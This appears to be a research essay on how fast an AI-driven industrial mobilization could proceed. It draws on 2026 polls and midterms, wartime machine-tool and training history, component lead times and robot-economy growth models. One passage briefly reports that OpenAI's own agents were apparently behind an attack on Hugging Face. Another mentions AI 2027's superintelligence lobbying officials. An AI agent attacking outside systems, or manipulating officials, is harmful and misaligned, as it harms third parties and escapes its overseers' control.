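Public opinion was even further from a mobilization than official policy was. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% of adults in a late September poll thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The parties differed more on competition with other countries than on human control.

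Americans did share a view of the danger, but it was mostly about the technology and the companies. In an October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that about two-thirds opposed building new data centers anywhere in the country. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarizes its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it.

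Data centers then became one of the most discussed issues in the midterms. Governor Abbott of Texas lost despite his pause on approvals. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that 32 of the 34 winners in the governor's races it had called supported stronger data center regulation, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Local voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 referendums with complete counts.

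Using zone-like powers can hurt politicians at the polls, as it did in Utah. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of the state senate, also chaired a state authority that can override county zoning. It approved early plans for an AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts north of the Great Salt Lake, where residents feared for their water. In June, Adams lost his Republican primary in one of the country's most conservative states. Two county commissioners who had backed the project also lost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

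The midterm elections are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI than the headlines suggested. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 AI "boosters" among the first 15 House Republicans to lose. But Republicans generally favor data centers, so many of the party's losing candidates in any bad year would be boosters. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* attributes the Democratic victory to discontent over the cost of living and the war against Iran. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but the subject ranked last of five issues. Opposition was broad, but it was not the main reason for most voters' choices.

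The Iran war seems to have lost the president's party votes, which is evidence that not every foreign conflict unites the country.

Congress can agree on building, within limits. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to protect electricity customers from the costs of large data centers, but Senate Democrats blocked it, holding out for stronger terms. The December permitting law also makes data centers pay for the power supply they need. The House voted unanimously for the Navy buildout in 1940, but that vote was to spend public money, while the House's aim in 2026 was to keep the public from having to pay.

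Alarm about China has so far led mainly to restrictions. In the fall, American officials reportedly suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a push by both parties for investigations and stricter limits on chip exports. Export controls are easier to agree on than industrial mobilization because they can slow a rival without requiring local construction, such as new power lines.

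### An accident at home or a lead abroad

Events in 2026 suggest that AI shocks tend to produce restraint or division. The most capable systems come from private American companies, so people blame those companies when something goes wrong. The benefits are uncertain, while AI raises electricity bills and strains local water supplies. The shock in *AI 2027* would probably have the same effect, since it begins when an American company announces AGI, and that company is unpopular in the scenario.

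The opposite view is that current polls are weak evidence of how people would respond to a clear Chinese lead or an attack, because neither has happened yet. Support for risking war to help Britain rose by 17 percentage points between June and September 1940, while the German air force was bombing British cities. Today's opposition to data centers could fade as quickly. A family that doesn't want one next door for the sake of chatbots might accept it if Chinese AI had just shut down the American power grid.

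Both views can be right because they concern different shocks. The evidence from 2026 is most relevant to an announcement of AGI by an American company, and it suggests that such an announcement would not produce agreement to mobilize. A direct attack would probably unite Congress within days, as Pearl Harbor did in 1941. The response to a Chinese lead without an attack is the hardest to predict. The reaction to Sputnik suggests that Congress would create new agencies and spend more within a year, but would not put the economy on a war footing. A president could start with existing powers, but from January he will need a Democratic Congress to fund anything large.

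It might also be hard to tell which kind of shock had happened. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a power grid during a crisis over Taiwan, many people would have blamed China in those nine days. Political agreement could then form around a mistake, and the resulting mobilization would be difficult to reverse. The new incident channel could help, provided each government believed the other.

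Pollsters could test which view is closer to the truth by describing the same local data center to two random groups of people and telling only one group that China had taken the lead in AI. If support for the data center was 20 or 30 points higher in that group among both parties, and the difference held when the question mentioned higher electricity bills, the case for unity would be much stronger. A rise only among Republicans would suggest a partisan split closer to the one over Covid.

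Actual decisions would be better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. If a Chinese company released a model plainly ahead of every American one, Congress could respond with export controls and bans, as it has been inclined to do, or it could fund power plants and factories within about ten months, as long as it took to create NASA. The states would be a harder test, because governors who won on promises to limit data centers would have to start approving them.

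## Skilled workers, machine tools and long-lead components

Even after Congress funds the projects and governors approve the sites, data centers need transformers, and robot factories need machine tools and people who can run them. Some of this equipment has a long lead time, so buyers must order it far ahead.

Suppose a plant's building takes 8 months to construct and its transformer takes 30 months to arrive, with both ordered on the day the government decides to build. The plant can't open before month 30, and installing and testing the transformer may delay it further. Engineers call the slowest chain of necessary steps the critical path, and speeding up any step outside it doesn't make the plant open sooner.

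| Change | Building ready | Transformer arrives | Plant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 8 | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Construction five times as fast | Month 1.6 | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Priority rating that moves the order forward | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Suitable transformer already in a warehouse | Month 8 | Month 0 | Month 8 |

A priority rating would save this plant 18 months, but other customers would wait longer because the rating doesn't increase production. Suppose the country's transformer makers deliver 10 a month and have 300 orders, so a new customer waits 30 months. If the government rates 20 of the orders, those customers get their transformers within two months, and the others wait up to two months longer. If it rates all 300, the average wait stays the same.

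Even with funding, a second transformer production line needs its own winding machines, magnetic steel and experienced winders. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a large-transformer plant in Virginia, which it planned to open in 2028.

During the Korean War, a priority rating did not guarantee prompt delivery of machine tools. A Houston company that made pipe fittings for the government's nuclear plant at Savannah River ordered a lathe in September 1950. The order was rated, but the maker promised delivery in May 1951 and then postponed it five times. By early 1952 the promised date was June of that year, 21 months after the order, according to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business's *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952). Toolmakers normally needed 6 to 12 months to build a machine.

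### The machine-tool shortage of 1940 to 1942

Machine tools are power-driven machines that cut or shape metal, such as lathes, grinders and presses. Every weapons factory of the 1940s needed them, and so did the companies that made machine tools. According to American Machinist, Mason Britton, who worked out priorities for the tools, found that officials wanted new plants but mostly didn't realize that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

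The machine tool industry was badly suited to rapid growth. TIME described it as some 800 small, family-owned firms that hardly used mass production. Demand had collapsed in the Depression, and many skilled toolmakers had left the trade. British and French orders arrived before the American program began, and Britain took about a fifth of production in 1940.

The table gives the value of output, unadjusted for price changes. The figures for 1939 to 1941 come from TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* and *Tooling up for 44-54?*, which give different figures for 1941. The 1942 figure comes from testimony to the Senate committee.

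| Year | Output, $ million | Unfilled orders at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | – |
| 1940 | 450 | About 12 months of work |
| 1941 | 775 to 840 | – |
| 1942 | 1,540 | About 9 months of work |

Machine tool output roughly doubled every year for three years, which is fast for an industry that depended on craftsmen. But the War Production Board asked for $166 million of tools a month in 1942, or about $2 billion for the year, and toolmakers delivered only about three-quarters of that. In December they had more than $1 billion of unfilled orders, according to *Machine Tools* (1942), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Times-Age.

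Several measures relieved the shortage. TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reports that toolmakers expanded their floor space by 30% in 1940. Their workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941. From March 1941 the government restricted deliveries to civilian customers, so car makers could no longer buy tools for new models. Rosenblatt (2018), an advocate of state-led industry, also credits the Defense Plant Corporation's "pool orders". The corporation ordered standard tools before anyone knew which factory would need them and paid 30% in advance, so toolmakers could expand without fearing that their customers would disappear when the war ended.

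New machines also reduced the number of tools and hours each weapon required. One special-purpose machine drilled and finished a set of holes in an aircraft engine's crankcase in 23 minutes, down from 2 hours and 12 minutes.

Machine tool output peaked in 1942, a year before munitions output, because factories needed most of their tools before they could reach full production. Once the new plants were largely equipped, toolmakers had less to do. Any forecast of a sudden rise in robot output should therefore include an earlier rise in output of the machines that make robot parts.

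The shortage of machine tools returned during the Korean War. Monthly shipments, including presses and other forming machines, rose from about $25 million in July 1950 to $48 million a year later. They reached $86 million in January 1952, six months after the government began a coordinated program for the industry. The program gave toolmakers the same priority for metal as military producers and first priority for machine tools for their own plants. It also eased price controls, kept toolmakers' workers out of the draft and placed more than $1 billion of pool orders.

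The waiting time fell from 23 months of output to 17 over the same period. Higher production accounts for the entire drop, since those output rates imply that the order book grew from about $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. The official who described the program's success was also a vice president of a large toolmaker, so he had reason to praise it. But the sequence makes sense, because giving lathe makers priority for steel and workers can increase the number of lathes instead of only changing which companies get them.

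### Germany's larger stock

Germany entered the war with more machine tools than the United States had. Ristuccia and Tooze count about 990,000 in German metalworking in 1938 and 941,000 in American metalworking at the start of 1940. By January 1945, Germany had 1.57 million and the United States had 1.52 million, and Germany had almost 50 percent more per worker.

Between 1939 and 1944, output per machine tool more than doubled in the United States but rose by only 28% in Germany. American firms concentrated their purchases on machines they lacked, such as automatic lathes that work on several pieces at once. German firms kept buying general-purpose lathes, and by the end of the war they had nearly three times as many engine lathes (the basic kind) per worker as American firms. The United States also had machines left idle by the Depression that it could put back to work, and its factories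 escaped bombing.

The American stock of machine tools grew by about 61% from early 1940 to the end of 1944, or 10% a year, which is a doubling time of about seven years. Annual production of new tools doubled every year at first, but the stock grew much more slowly because it was already very large compared with the number of tools being added.

A country with idle machines can raise output much faster by running them than by building new ones. In *AI 2027*, the zones' economy doubles in about a year, so their stock of machine tools would have to double too, unless factories used each machine far more intensively or needed fewer machines for the same output.

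### Training workers in months

New factories also needed people who could run the machines. In August 1940 the government created Training Within Industry, a service that helped companies train their own workers. One of its first problems was a shortage of lens grinders, whose trade took about five years to learn. The staff divided the work into separate jobs, gave the simpler ones to less skilled people, and found that newcomers could learn the rest in months.

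The service's best-known course took ten hours and taught supervisors how to train new workers. They learned to break a task into steps, demonstrate it, have the worker do it while explaining each step, and check back later. A small national staff trained instructors, who then trained supervisors in the plants, so the program could grow quickly. By 1945 the program had issued about 1.75 million certificates in more than 16,000 plants.

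Most of the plants the program surveyed reported cutting training time by at least a quarter, but these were the program's own figures, from companies that had chosen to take part. The method worked better for repetitive factory jobs than for toolmaking, where a worker had to solve a new problem with each machine.

Labor shortages persisted as other limits on production eased. War Production Board officials reported that components had held up production for at least half of 1943, but that by 1944 the remaining shortages were mostly of particular skills in particular places. In the fall of 1944, the armed services' plans for an early victory led to cutbacks, and some workers left for other jobs. When orders rose again, factories couldn't quickly get those workers back.

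Today's data center builders need electricians, whose apprenticeships usually take four to five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year until 2034, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupations. Short courses could prepare people to pull cable or assemble standard parts. But most states require a license for independent electrical work, and experienced workers still have to connect and test high-voltage equipment.

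Welders are also hard to find, although the largest estimates of the shortage come from a trade association and include replacements for retiring workers. The clearest evidence comes from the submarine yards, which as of 2025 had been delivering about 1.2 attack submarines a year, compared with the Navy's goal of two, even though Congress had spent billions on suppliers and recruitment. Many new shipyard workers leave within a year. Higher pay would help keep them, but it would also draw some welders and electricians away from other projects the government wants.

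### Waiting for power equipment and chips

In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, or about 30 months, for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Tim Fist's proposal for American compute zones gives a shorter wait of one to two years for large transformers. The wait depends on the transformer's size, its maker and whether the buyer has reserved a place in the queue. Switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, often took around a year to arrive.

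At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines and planned to raise its annual output to about 20 gigawatts. Even at that higher rate, it had about four years of work, compared with about one year for American machine toolmakers at the end of 1940. Turbine makers have expanded cautiously for a similar reason to the toolmakers, because their last boom, in the early 2000s, left them with idle factories.

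Chipmaking tools are an even tighter limit. ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, sold 44 of them in 2024. Customers usually order more than a year ahead. ASML can't quickly add a second source of supply because its machines depend on mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. Unlike transformers, these machines have no close substitute at the same cost and quality.

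AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. By late 2025, demand from AI companies had made ordinary memory scarce as well, and Micron said it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. That moved existing output to AI customers, much as a priority rating would. Adding new output takes longer. Micron announced a memory plant in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022 and was expecting its first silicon wafers in mid-2027.

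The United States would also need foreign machine tools. *Machine Tools* (Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg, 2021) names China, Germany and Japan as the most important producers. China uses nearly all of its output at home, while the other major producers export a substantial part of theirs. By value, China made roughly a third of the world's machine tools in 2024 and the United States less than a tenth. In 1940 Britain had to compete with American factories for American tools. In an AI race, American factories would have to compete with German and Japanese factories for the tools made in those countries, and might lose access to Chinese tools.

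### The August 2026 order on grid equipment

American policy could make some of these waits longer. On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local grids. According to National Law Review (2026), his Executive Order 14421 lets the Energy Department block or set conditions on purchases, imports and installations of equipment linked to certain foreign entities. The order can cover transformers, circuit breakers, batteries, backup generators and control systems, and their software and maintenance.

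The order bans purchases of foreign equipment only when the department finds both a link to a covered entity and a security risk, and even then the department can approve a purchase with safeguards. Equipment used only for local distribution is exempt. Purchases made before the order are generally unaffected, but the department can act on them in some circumstances and can also impose conditions on existing equipment.

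The department's rules are due by December 24. Until they are final, a data center developer has to guess whether a transformer ordered now will be legal to install when it arrives in two years. Some developers will probably pay more for a supplier that seems safe. If many do, the queues at those suppliers will grow even if the department never blocks a transformer.

The administration treats foreign dependence as a danger to the grid, citing the risks of remote access and supply disruptions. Analysts at the consultancy Rystad Energy think the dependence on China is concentrated in batteries, as UA.News' *Rystad* (2026) reports. They give these shares of the value of American imports in the year to June 2026:

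| Equipment | From China | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | 50% | South Korea 15%, Japan 13% |
| Transformers | 3% | South Korea, Mexico and Canada, 48% together |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Less than 1% | South Korea, Mexico and Canada, 74% together |

Import shares can understate dependence on China, because a transformer from Mexico may contain Chinese parts, or its maker may have Chinese investors. The rules could cover such companies, depending on how the department defines a covered foreign entity. A narrow definition would mainly affect batteries, for which Rystad sees no other supplier large enough to replace China. A broad definition could also disrupt the supply of transformers and breakers.

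Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. Import values show how much equipment the country would have to replace if trade with China stopped, but not whether a small number of Chinese components could let someone disable part of the grid. The import shares matter more for the speed of a buildout, and they suggest that the order would disrupt battery supply most. That would be a problem for data centers, which use batteries to cope with weak grid connections. The plan for the Energy Department's own project at Paducah includes 2.6 gigawatts of batteries.

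Incentives helped to move much of the assembly of inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, out of China, but the move took several years. The declared value of China's inverter exports to the United States fell by 34% from 2022 to 2025, which Rystad attributes to an American tax credit for domestic manufacturing.

### Robots and their gearboxes

For robots, Denain and Rivière estimate how long a new factory takes when demand is very high and money is no obstacle:

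| Type of factory | Time |
|---|---|
| New plant in China, at best | 6 to 9 months |
| New plant in China, usually | 10 to 12 months |
| New plant in most Western countries | More than 2 years |
| Conversion of an American car plant | 6 to 10 months |

Denain and Rivière's main example of a conversion is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which took 8 to 10 months to go from gasoline to electric vehicles. Ford was still making cars there, so a change to robots could take longer. They also estimate that it would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run factories making 10 million humanoids a year. Most of the jobs wouldn't require advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction.

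The factories would then need parts. A motor spins quickly but with little force, so most robot joints have a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million suitable planetary reducers a year, the type used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Each humanoid needs 6, so that is enough for 500,000 robots a year. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, at 2 million a year and 4 per robot.

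The cap of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so it isn't limiting production yet. But it assumes every reducer goes into a humanoid, and makers of industrial robot arms need them too. The cap would also fall if robots had more elaborate hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorized drives) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think wide use of such hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Tripling it would lower the cap to about 170,000.

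Other parts set higher limits. Current production of torque sensors, which measure force, or high-resolution encoders, which measure position, would support about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Servo motors would support about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are so common that robots would use only a small share of them.

Denain and Rivière expect the reducer cap to rise. Reducers require precision, but they are much easier to make than advanced chips, and Chinese companies are already expanding. They expect output to grow at least twofold by 2028 and fourfold by 2030. After a large demand shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

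For a shock at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusually good luck and simple designs. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would need about 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times current output. That production rate, 12 million robots a year, is near the top of their range for three years after the shock, but in the scenario it is reached within four to six months of the zones' appearance.

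### Stocks, substitutes and simpler designs

Using equipment that already exists would relieve shortages fastest. Officials could find spare transformers, unused turbines or idle machine tools within weeks and move some of them within months. But such stocks run out, and owners often resist giving them up. In August 1942, Surplus Record (1942), a trade publication for machinery dealers, complained that some firms were holding back critical tools while agencies hesitated to seize them.

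In 1952, the US government tried to recover machine tools it had sold cheaply to schools after World War II. One Florida high school had a lathe in a shed, still in its crate. By May, four months after the recovery agreement, officials had found 2,681 machines but assigned only 397 to defense work. Senate Select Committee on Small Business records show that the effort saved money, but the number of machines found was small compared with the roughly 300,000 that American toolmakers built in 1942.

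Substitution could take months to a year or two. A data center that can't get a large turbine can use several small ones or gas engines, as xAI did in Memphis, although they usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity. Waiting lists for this equipment would also grow long if everyone did the same. Batteries can help a site manage with a smaller grid connection, if the August order doesn't cut off their supply.

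Redesign is slower to start but can do more. Engineers could give warehouse robots simple grippers instead of hands with dozens of joints, and Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for simple hardware. Utilities could agree on a few standard transformer designs, so that factories could make them in long runs and a spare would fit more than one site. The first robots might benefit within a year, but utilities would need longer to agree on designs and test them. Few such options exist for extreme ultraviolet lithography or for the experienced workers who start up chip plants.

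A government could also order transformers and turbines before it knows exactly where it will use them, as happened with machine tools in the 1940s. In the example of the plant whose building takes 8 months and whose transformer takes 30, ordering the transformer 22 months before the decision to build would make both ready 8 months after that decision. If AGI never arrived, utilities could probably still use most standard transformers, so the government would risk less than by building an empty robot factory.

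## Whether superintelligent management would shorten the lags

Humans planned and ran every mobilization in the historical record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a faster one because superintelligent systems would direct it at every level. They imagine almost a million such systems, each as far above Elon Musk in the relevant skills as Musk is above an ordinary manager of data center construction. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers stay in charge of robot production. Both forecasts could be right if AI management accounts for the difference in speed between them.

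### A tenfold gain from human workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots take over all physical work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things at the atomic scale. The first stage could begin soonest because it needs better AI but not better robots. In that stage, an AI would supervise workers through cameras and microphones, much as in *AI 2027*.

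Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough. They estimate that directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Factor | Increase | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x | In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3x | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
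| More manual workers | About 2x | Assumption that many office workers switch to manual work |

If performance is normally distributed, only about one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the mean. Step-by-step advice might bring many people near that level at wiring or fitting parts. It would help less on an assembly line, where a fast worker still has to wait for the next car.

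The threefold gain from better organization looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller figure in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AGI could supply, such as management, research and information technology. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by 10 to 20%.

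The two estimates use different benchmarks, and Davidson and Hadshar allow for AI that manages better than any human. But they may count some gains twice, since the best firms do well partly because they have the best workers.

Doubling the number of workers would not double output unless they also had machines to use. Factories could add shifts, but the Pentagon's maximum production rate for the Apache helicopter is only 47% above its one-shift rate.

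History gives some support for a large gain. Under human managers, output per American aircraft worker more than quadrupled between January 1941 and May 1944. But the industry was then moving from building planes largely by hand to mass production, a change that modern car plants made long ago.

A tenfold gain would be just enough to raise output at the converted car plants in *AI 2027* from 100,000 robots a month to a million. The plants would also need ten times as many motors and gearboxes, so the makers of those parts would need a similar gain. A gain like this could happen only once, because human workers can't keep getting faster.

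### Robots that build robots

Further growth would require robots to replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a stock of robots would take to double, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI.

The first method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half its physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. Better control by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

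The second method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that matched the best workers and ran day and night might do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would mean building new factories within weeks, at great expense. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

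Robots would get cheaper with production experience, so growth would accelerate. Davidson and Hadshar think the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They suggest doubling times of days or weeks as an eventual limit, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days. But they write that it would take years to produce millions of humanoids even after someone had developed a perfect one.

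### What each industry needs from the others

Binder calculates the growth rate in more detail in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and assumes that robots and AI do all the work using that year's production methods.

A simple economy shows why such tables imply a maximum growth rate. Suppose it takes a ton of steel to build a machine. In a year, each machine in a steel mill makes three tons, and each machine in a workshop builds 1.5 new machines. An economy with 120 machines grows fastest with 40 in mills and 80 in workshops. The mills then make 120 tons of steel, which the workshops use to build 120 new machines. With 60 in each, the workshops build only 90 machines, and half the steel is left over.

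With hundreds of industries, the balance is:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of industries' outputs. *A* is what they use up in production, *D* is what they use to replace worn-out equipment, and *B* is the stock of buildings and machines needed for each dollar of annual output. The growth rate *g* is the fastest that all industries can sustain together if they reinvest everything. 1/*g* is the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*, and output doubles in ln 2 / *g* years.

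With free labor and plants running as they do now, *g* is 0.61 a year and output doubles in 1.1 years. With round-the-clock staffing, *g* is 0.85 and output doubles in 0.82 years. Binder then adds costs one at a time. Most of the doubling times below follow from his growth rates:

| Addition to the model | Current operation, years | Round-the-clock staffing, years |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 1.1 | 0.82 |
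| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots and computing make little difference because they would be a small part of such an economy. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour, so a robot working around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. Consumption makes the largest difference, and it depends on how much of the new output people want to use rather than reinvest.

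In the third part of the series, Binder lets the automated economy change its methods. For example, factories no longer need offices for human staff and can use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. His central estimate of the doubling time then falls to four to eight months, but he is less sure of several of these changes.

### Four years to the first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the United States lacks. Machinery is about 1% of American output, but it would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from about 5% to nearly 20%.

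In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the fastest route from one mix to the other while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months. Energy production, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes much longer because the industry is already large, which leaves little slack to redirect, and because power plants need a lot of equipment per unit of output.

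With plants running as they do now, energy output takes just over four years to double. Round-the-clock operation cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction lags bring it back to about four. The next doubling takes a little over two years, because by then the economy has built more of the industries it needs. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, because much of that stock is housing and most of the rest is in use.

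The zones in *AI 2027* could grow faster than this at first, because they can buy power, steel and machines from the rest of the economy, which is not doubling. Binder's result matters more once the zones make up a large part of the economy.

Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use around the fourth year, when the stock is doubling roughly every year. That implies production of about 14 million a year, so the model reaches the *AI 2027* rate of a million robots a month about four years after full automation. A government that put robots first might get there sooner, since the model maximizes overall growth, which requires fairly few robots.

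### From 200,000 robots a year to 12 million

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. In an illustration by Denain and Rivière, companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, when a demand shock hits. Reaching 12 million a year from there would take a 60-fold rise, or nearly six doublings. The table shows how long this would take at several growth rates.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time for a 60-fold rise |
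|---|---|---|
| US fighters in the Second World War | 8 months | 4 years |
| US tanks in the Second World War | 6 months | 2.7 years |
| Denain and Rivière, 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 | 6 to 8 months | 3.1 to 3.8 years |
| US fighters, with doubling five times as fast | 1.6 months | 10 months |
| US tanks, with doubling five times as fast | 1.1 months | 7 months |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, by the end of 2028 | 2 months | 12 months |
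| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, by mid-2028 | 1 month | 6 months |

The scenario's dates therefore roughly match a fivefold speedup of American wartime growth. In an ordinary market forecast reported by Fortune (2026), Bank of America expects annual shipments of 1.2 million humanoids by 2030, a tenth of the scenario's rate.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to *AI 2027* because its slowdown ending counts all the new kinds of robot, many of them immobile factory machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Adding these to the 200,000 humanoids would cut the required rise from 60-fold to about 16-fold. Under the widest definition, the world already makes more than a million robots a month, most of them vacuum cleaners.

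Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume in a footnote that Tesla and other companies have built large fleets of robots, and factories for them, by 2027. These would give mobilization a head start, as the aircraft orders of 1940 did, although the footnote gives no numbers.

### Which delays intelligence could shorten

Some of the worst wartime delays came from bad information and bad decisions. American planners underestimated the Army's need for copper about 40-fold, and German factories made 425 aircraft models and variants. More recently, the Army chose unproven equipment for its shell plant at Mesquite. A very capable planner might have avoided all of these mistakes. It could also compare thousands of robot designs in simulation, trace a fault to its cause in minutes, and adjust every supplier's schedule when one part is late.

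AI could also speed up training. By watching through cameras in workers' glasses, it could give the kind of step-by-step instruction that wartime training courses offered, in every factory at once.

Physical processes leave less room for improvement. Binder's third part gives several current durations and assumes how far AGI could shorten them:

| Process | Current time | Assumption for AGI |
|---|---|---|
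| Curing of precast concrete | 2 weeks | No change |
| Production cycle of the most advanced chips | 90 days | About a third |
| Shipping | Varies by type of transport | 1.3 to 3 times faster |

Toolmaking is slow partly for the same reasons, and partly because of queues. Binder estimates that a large transformer takes about three months to manufacture, but the total wait is about 30 months. An AI could reorder the queue, but only new capacity would shorten the average wait.

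Experiments also take time. Testing whether a gearbox lasts 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months at normal speed. Engineers can shorten the test by using heavier loads, but then they have to know that these cause the same kind of wear. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that superintelligences would need much less real-world testing because they would have excellent simulations. That is plausible for a robot's movements, which engineers already simulate, but less plausible for a new material or chemical process.

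Binder uses a one-industry model to show how such delays limit growth. If capital would grow at rate *k* without any delay, and new equipment takes *L* years to become useful, the actual growth rate satisfies:

*g* = *k* e^(−*gL*)

If *k* is 2 a year and the delay is six months, output doubles in 7.3 months. If AI made the economy five times as productive, so that *k* was 10, but left the delay unchanged, output would double in 3.1 months, which is only 2.3 times as fast. In this illustration, a rise that takes about three years at wartime growth rates would take about 15 months. To get the full fivefold speedup, AI would also have to shorten the delays fivefold.

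It is also harder for AI to improve on the best human managers than on average ones. Tesla's Shanghai plant and xAI's Memphis data center each went up within months. Binder's model of construction under AGI uses roughly the fastest times builders have already achieved. An AI that brought every project up to that standard would make most American construction several times faster. The gain would be smaller in China, where Denain and Rivière already allow only 6 to 9 months for a new robot factory.

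Getting consent from officials and voters is a separate problem. Binder's calculation in the third part removes all regulatory and administrative time, while *AI 2027* has its superintelligence win officials over through lobbying. Kokotajlo and colleagues think their scenario would work even if the system were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The 2026 elections are evidence against that, at least for building sites, because voters approved restrictions in nearly every local referendum even though data center companies had plenty of lobbyists.

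### Early evidence from factories

Real factories have so far reported much smaller gains than these models imply. The appliance maker Midea uses an AI "factory brain" with 14 software agents to coordinate robots and other machines at a washing machine plant in Jingzhou, China, according to Slashdot's *Robots and AI Are Already Remaking the Chinese Economy*. Midea reports that its revenue per employee rose nearly 40% between 2015 and 2024. That is less than 4% a year, but the figure covers the whole company over a period when most AI was far weaker than it is now.

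In the 1980s General Motors tried to run a "lights-out" factory, one without workers, in Saginaw, Michigan. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, the robots could not tell car models apart, and the company eventually shut the plant down. Those robots could barely perceive their surroundings, so their failure is weak evidence about machines controlled by AGI. But the article also reports that most factories are still far from full automation, with 177 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2024.

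### Objections and replies

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarizes the skeptics' case as two objections: a shortage of computing power would slow progress toward superintelligence, and factory construction times and regulations would then slow its effect on the economy. Binder replies to several versions of the second objection in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

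One objection is that some tasks will resist automation. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This works if the remaining task is easy to learn. If the task is connecting high-voltage equipment, which requires years of training, a shortage of trained workers could last through the first few years of a mobilization.

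Another objection is that companies take years to adopt new technology. Binder considers a few years trivial when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting whether the economy will eventually be transformed, but not for predicting whether factories will make a million robots a month within a year of a decision.

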